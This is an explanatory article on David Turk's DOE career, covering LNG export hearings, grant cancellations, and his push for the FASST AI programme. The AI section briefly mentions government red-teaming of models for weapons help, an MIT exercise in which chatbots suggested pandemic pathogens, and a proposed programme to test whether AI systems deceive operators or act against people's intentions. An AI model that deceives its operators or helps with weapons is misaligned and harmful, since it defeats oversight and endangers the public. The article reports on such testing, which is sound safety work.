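Manchin pointed out that American gas had cost about $2.50 per thousand cubic feet in both 2016 and 2023, although exports had grown from almost nothing. Producers had drilled more. Turk replied that gas in Europe and Asia cost five to six times as much, and that the Energy Information Administration, DOE's independent statistics agency, expected American prices to move towards foreign ones as exports rose. Angus King of Maine, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, cited Australia, where he said prices had risen fivefold after an export boom.

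Manchin's figures showed only that the market had absorbed exports so far, and Turk was right that they could not show what would happen at two or three times the volume. But the same agency expected American exports to reach only 27.3 billion cubic feet a day in 2050, a figure Turk himself cited. If that was right, companies would leave much of the export volume DOE had already authorised unused, and refusing further applications would do little to protect consumers. Manchin made a similar point when he said the market had already paused those projects.

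Barrasso asked whether it was wise to give allies a reason to buy gas from Russia or Iran. Turk agreed that American gas was preferable, but said the pause didn't affect existing exports, plants under construction or anything already authorised. He said European demand was falling and the strongest growth would be in China. He also quoted the European Commission as seeing no "short- or medium-term" effect on Europe's supply.

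James Watson of Eurogas, which represents European gas companies, testified after him and was unconvinced. He said that Europe was still buying 50 billion cubic metres of Russian gas a year and that no European government had welcomed the pause. The Commission's statement left out the long term, which matters to companies signing contracts that last decades. Manchin added that European demand had fallen partly because high prices had driven industry away, and that it might recover.

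**Climate.** Barrasso and others argued that American gas was cleaner than Russian gas and far cleaner than coal. Turk did not dispute this, but said the comparison left out methane leaks and the long life of the terminals. He cited an IEA scenario in which the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050 and LNG demand falls by 75 percent. Barrasso answered with a chart of four forecasts, including one from DOE's own statistics agency, that showed gas demand outside the United States rising until 2050. Unlike these forecasts of where the world was heading, the IEA scenario described what would have to happen for it to meet a target.

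Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi asked why DOE had told an environmental group in July 2023 that its standards were already rigorous, then paused LNG export approvals six months later. Turk answered with the export figures and said the department's lawyers were comfortable. Twenty-three Republican state attorneys general had already called the pause illegal because the law requires approval unless DOE shows that the exports would harm the public interest, according to Marianas Variety's *Top Biden official at Senate hearing defends LNG pause*.

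Turk had a stronger case when he said that a pause had precedent. Riedl told the committee that DOE had kept processing applications during every earlier study, but DOE approved no new terminal for these countries between May 2011 and May 2013, while it waited for research on prices. The pause was harder to reconcile with Turk's own earlier position. In 2021 he had told senators that everything depended on the particular application, and now DOE was holding up all of them together. He told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that individual decisions needed a better general analysis behind them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why DOE had to stop making decisions in the meantime.

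### The study and the reversal

Members of Congress looked for ways to end the pause. S&P Global (2024) reported that by late February a bipartisan group in the House wanted to bar DOE from spending money to change its standards, and Barrasso had drafted a time limit for DOE's reviews. Neither proposal became law. In July 2024 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered DOE to lift the pause, in a case brought by 16 states. DOE appealed and approved one application, for a terminal in Mexico that uses American gas, but continued its study.

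Turk had promised the study in "months, not years". Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, had predicted that it would conveniently miss the election. Both were right. DOE published it on 17 December 2024, six weeks after Donald Trump won. It found that unlimited exports could raise American wholesale gas prices by more than 30 percent by 2050 and cost the average household over $100 a year. Granholm also highlighted the finding that additional American gas would displace more renewable energy than coal worldwide. This weakened the climate argument for exports, which Turk had accepted in some cases in 2021. Granholm said that continuing as before was neither sustainable nor advisable, but didn't recommend a ban.

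She had no time to act on it because the public comment period ran past the end of Biden's term. Trump ordered DOE to resume its reviews on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the following month the department approved exports from a new Louisiana terminal, Commonwealth LNG. In May it finished reviewing the comments and concluded, from the same study, that more exports were in the public interest.

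### What the next administration did with the new offices

The Trump administration also took apart much of the new structure. DOE paid most of the large grants in stages, so it could still cancel agreements that companies had signed for money they had not yet received. In May 2025 the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, ended 24 awards worth $3.7 billion, most of them for carbon capture and cleaner factories. In October the department cancelled awards for another 223 projects, worth about $7.6 billion, including the hydrogen hubs in California and the Pacific Northwest. It said the projects made poor use of public money.

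Nearly all the October cancellations were in states that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. The city of St Paul and other grant holders sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that choosing projects to cancel in this way violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The ruling covered only the awards in that case.

A new organisation chart in November 2025 dropped the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, less than four years after it opened. The lending office survived with different priorities. It is now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, according to Northey (2026), in *Former DOE officials join DC law firm*. In January 2026 the department said it had cancelled or was rewriting about $83 billion of the loans and guarantees made under Biden.

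### Columbia and the Hewlett Foundation

Turk left office in January 2025 and became a Distinguished Visiting Fellow at Columbia University's energy policy centre. The Conservation Fund, an American charity that protects land, lists him on its board of directors.

On 6 October 2025 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, named Turk director of its environment programme. According to *Top Biden energy official lands new environment post* (Bravender, 2025), he was due to start on 1 December and work alongside his predecessor, Jonathan Pershing, before taking over. Pershing had once been a deputy special envoy in the same State Department climate office as Turk. According to the job notice, *Program Director* (Hewlett Foundation, 2025), the director manages all the programme's grant decisions, and the programme covers climate change worldwide and conservation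 in the western United States.

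## What did he argue about artificial intelligence, and what came of it?

On 7 September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, Turk argued to the Senate energy committee for a larger federal role in AI. He wanted DOE to build its own AI systems for science and national security, and to help find out whether the systems companies were building could be dangerous.

Turk (2023), in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, began by describing the department's existing resources. It ran four of the ten fastest "openly benchmarked" supercomputers in the world, including the fastest, Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Its 34 user facilities, where outside scientists can use expensive research instruments, produced large amounts of data for training AI models. Its laboratories employed more than 70,000 people. Some were already using AI, and the weapons laboratories had cut the time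 for certain analyses of weapons materials from weeks to seconds.

The figures were less impressive than they sounded. The speed rankings include only machines whose owners submit results, so they could not show that DOE had more computing power for AI than Google or Microsoft. The 70,000 included support staff, and a Senate bill the following year gave the number of scientists, engineers and researchers as just over 40,000.

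He then argued that rival governments were investing heavily. He expected Chinese investment in AI to reach nearly $27 billion by 2026, and said China was copying the American system of national laboratories. Manchin compared a similar figure with the $3.3 billion a year the US government was spending. The Chinese figure appears to come from a market forecast that included private spending, which would make the comparison misleading.

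Turk also argued that to stay ahead, the United States needed AI systems that people could trust in "high-consequence uses, from healthcare to aerospace". The kind of made-up answer that may only be a nuisance in a chatbot could cause a blackout if it came from software that helps run the power grid.

Finally, he said that industry could not manage the risks alone. Companies can't see much of the relevant information about threats because intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories keep it secret. They invest in what their customers want, which may leave other people exposed to harm. They also face state-backed competitors.

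The point about secrecy is the strongest. To judge whether an AI model has given someone real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified. The argument is weaker for biology, where scientists publish much of the dangerous knowledge and other departments have their own experts. Competition from China is a reason for some kind of government support, but not necessarily for a programme at DOE.

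Turk listed many risks, including discrimination, threats to privacy and civil liberties, manipulation of information and markets, and help with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He said DOE was already studying how AI could shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear weapon, but he gave no results.

### The senators' questions

Manchin was most worried about biological weapons. He described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, Turk called the exercise "a real eye-opener". He said the laboratories could help because they also worked for other agencies and could handle secret intelligence.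 When Manchin pressed Turk on guardrails, Turk said this was why the government needed to invest.

Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who testified beside Turk, said more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States. That was too many for people to check by hand, he said, so the laboratories would need AI systems to test other AI systems. They would also need basic research on alignment, the problem of making models act in line with human values, which he said nobody yet knew how to solve. Another witness, Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University, cautioned that a genetic sequence is still many steps away from a weapon that could cause mass harm.

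Barrasso asked whether the work of Chinese nationals at the laboratories was worth the risk of espionage. Turk didn't answer directly, but said DOE barred people who had taken part in foreign talent recruitment programmes, put extra protections on six sensitive technologies, including AI, and had counterintelligence officers covering every laboratory. He added that more than 90 percent of the top foreign doctoral students in AI were still in the United States five years after graduating.

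Turk acknowledged other weaknesses. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked whether the government could counter false information like that spread after the Maui wildfires, and he said it had some of the necessary systems but not enough. When Murkowski asked about cyberattacks, he said "we're not there where we need to be". He was more hopeful about the government's use of AI, saying it could learn from old permit applications and speed up new ones. But he accepted Murkowski's warning that it would be less useful in places like Alaska, where basic data were missing.

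### What FASST would have done

Turk had brought to the hearing a proposal called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. He announced it publicly on 7 May 2024 at an AI conference in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Such a model would learn from measurements and simulations as well as ordinary text, and might suggest a new battery material for a laboratory to make and test.

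The department published a roadmap on 16 July. In Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it promised to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". Six days earlier, Manchin and Murkowski had introduced a bill to give the programme a legal basis. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) divided it into four parts:

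| Part | What DOE would do |
|---|---|
| Data | Collect scientific data, prepare them for training AI and control access to sensitive material |
| Computing | Build more energy-efficient AI computers and places to test new hardware and software |
| Models | Develop large models for science and national security, and study their safety and reliability |
| Applications | Adapt the models to particular problems in science, energy and security |

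The bill also called for at least eight research centres at the national laboratories and 500 new researchers. A separate programme would assess whether AI systems could help make weapons or malicious software, deceive their operators, or act on their own against people's intentions. The original text authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in its annual budget laws. The Biden administration asked for $455 million for the first year.

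### The profit motive

Turk gave a more political version of his argument in a FedScoop interview, *Deputy Energy secretary sees role in counteracting AI industry’s ‘profit motive’*. He said AI companies employed good people but had shareholders and competed intensely, so they would neglect some socially valuable uses that were unlikely to make much money soon. He didn't expect one AI system to serve every purpose, and wanted the government to invest in models for physics, biology and other sciences.

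He also wanted government experts to red-team powerful models, or deliberately try to get dangerous results out of them, before companies released them widely. One test would be whether a terrorist could use a model to build a chemical or biological weapon. Turk said DOE had relationships with Anthropic and other AI companies and was working with the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department was setting up. He said the country also needed "to have the regulations in place", but didn't say what they should require or whether the government should be able to stop a release. When FedScoop asked what the laboratories had found to be the biggest risks, he talked mainly about the need for staff and testing.

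A public laboratory has no shareholders to satisfy, which is a good reason to involve it in testing. But in the same interview Turk said the United States had to "out-compete" China, and such competition could put officials under pressure to hurry, as it does companies.

### How well the case holds up

FASST would have been expensive. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist, told Axios that $455 million was only a starting point and that the programme would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years, so even the bill's $12 billion might not have been enough. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), Manchin argued that building on the existing laboratories would save money. It would save on buildings and experienced staff, but AI computers go out of date quickly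 and DOE would have to keep replacing them. Manchin also cited a letter of support from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, AMD, Intel, Arm and Micron, which sell or design the kinds of equipment FASST would have needed.

Hiring was another difficulty. Turk admitted at the 2023 hearing that companies could pay "an awful lot more" than the government, but said that outstanding computers and data would attract researchers, and that the laboratories could be more flexible than a government office because most of their staff are not civil servants. These advantages probably help to recruit scientists who want to work on fusion or nuclear security, but the argument is less convincing for the few people who know how to train the largest models.

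Other agencies already had AI programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had written a framework for managing AI risks and housed the new AI Safety Institute. Maria Cantwell of Washington State asked how NIST and DOE would work together. Stevens proposed that NIST supply the methods and DOE the computers and expertise, and Turk agreed that the two needed to do more together. This was a sensible division for nuclear risks, but it left open who would be in charge of biology and cybersecurity.

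It was also doubtful whether public laboratories could keep up with the companies. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's office for emerging technologies, told Axios that FASST would focus on problems that companies wouldn't or couldn't take on. But Stevens had told the senators that general models were already useful in science, perhaps a decade earlier than researchers had expected. If that continued, DOE would have less need to build its own large models.

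The history of AlphaFold supports both sides. Google DeepMind built the system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so private firms do invest in basic science. But DeepMind trained it on a public archive that scientists had spent decades filling, in part with measurements from DOE's X-ray facilities. The department's data and instruments look harder for a company to replace than its models.

Kaushik also warned that if DOE trained one powerful model on large amounts of secret data, an adversary who broke into it might get everything at once. Turk's testimony called for classified models but didn't discuss this risk.

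### What Congress did, and what became of the testing

The Senate committee approved a revised bill, which Manchin reported to the full Senate on 21 November 2024. It kept FASST but dropped the $2.4 billion a year. It also added checks on foreign visitors to the laboratories, similar to what Barrasso had asked for. According to the bill, DOE had given about 40,000 foreign citizens access to laboratory sites, information or technology in the 2023 budget year, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

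The bill never became law, and its entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct (*Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024). Congress then largely extended existing spending levels through 2025 instead of writing a new budget, so FASST did not get the separate funding DOE had requested.

By May 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that looks after nuclear weapons, was red-teaming companies' AI models under an executive order Biden had signed the previous October. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a larger role in helping American companies compete. The center remained responsible for testing models for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

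Cooperation on nuclear risks continued. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a filter to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. This is close to what Turk had described, because the company needed the government's knowledge to decide what was dangerous. But the arrangement was voluntary, and the FASST bill would not have changed that, since it put duties on DOE and none on AI companies. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had voted against Turk's confirmation, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require evaluation at DOE for the most advanced models.

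### The Genesis Mission

Trump revived much of the scientific side of FASST under another name. On 24 November 2025 he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in research, with DOE in the lead. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the department to use federal scientific data to train models and create AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate research. It compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, as Turk had in his 2023 testimony.

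Hendrix, in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, noted that FASST was also meant to coordinate the laboratories' supercomputers and combine their data. Genesis puts more emphasis on robotic laboratories, where AI helps choose and run experiments, and has no obvious equivalent of the FASST bill's broad programme on AI risks. It also relies openly on the companies whose motives Turk had questioned. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic among Genesis's partners, although DOE was already working with several of them under Turk.

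Trump could start Genesis without a new law, but he still needed money from Congress. A budget law of July 2025 had provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. The total was less than the first-year request for FASST. IFP found that most of the remaining money for Genesis came from DOE's regular research budget.

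In July 2026 the administration announced a much larger figure, more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). On 22 July, the day of the mission's summit, the Department of Energy (2026) reported over $800 million more in commitments from partners. The federal total covers research awards and other support across the government, so it isn't comparable with the $2.4 billion a year in new spending that the FASST bill would have authorised for DOE alone.

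The administration also requested $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing. Much of this was a transfer, since the request took the same amount from the department's Office of Science. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the House spending bill left the new office unfunded and gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than Trump had requested. Critics had already complained, the American Institute of Physics reported, that the administration was cutting research grants and dismissing scientists whom Genesis would need.
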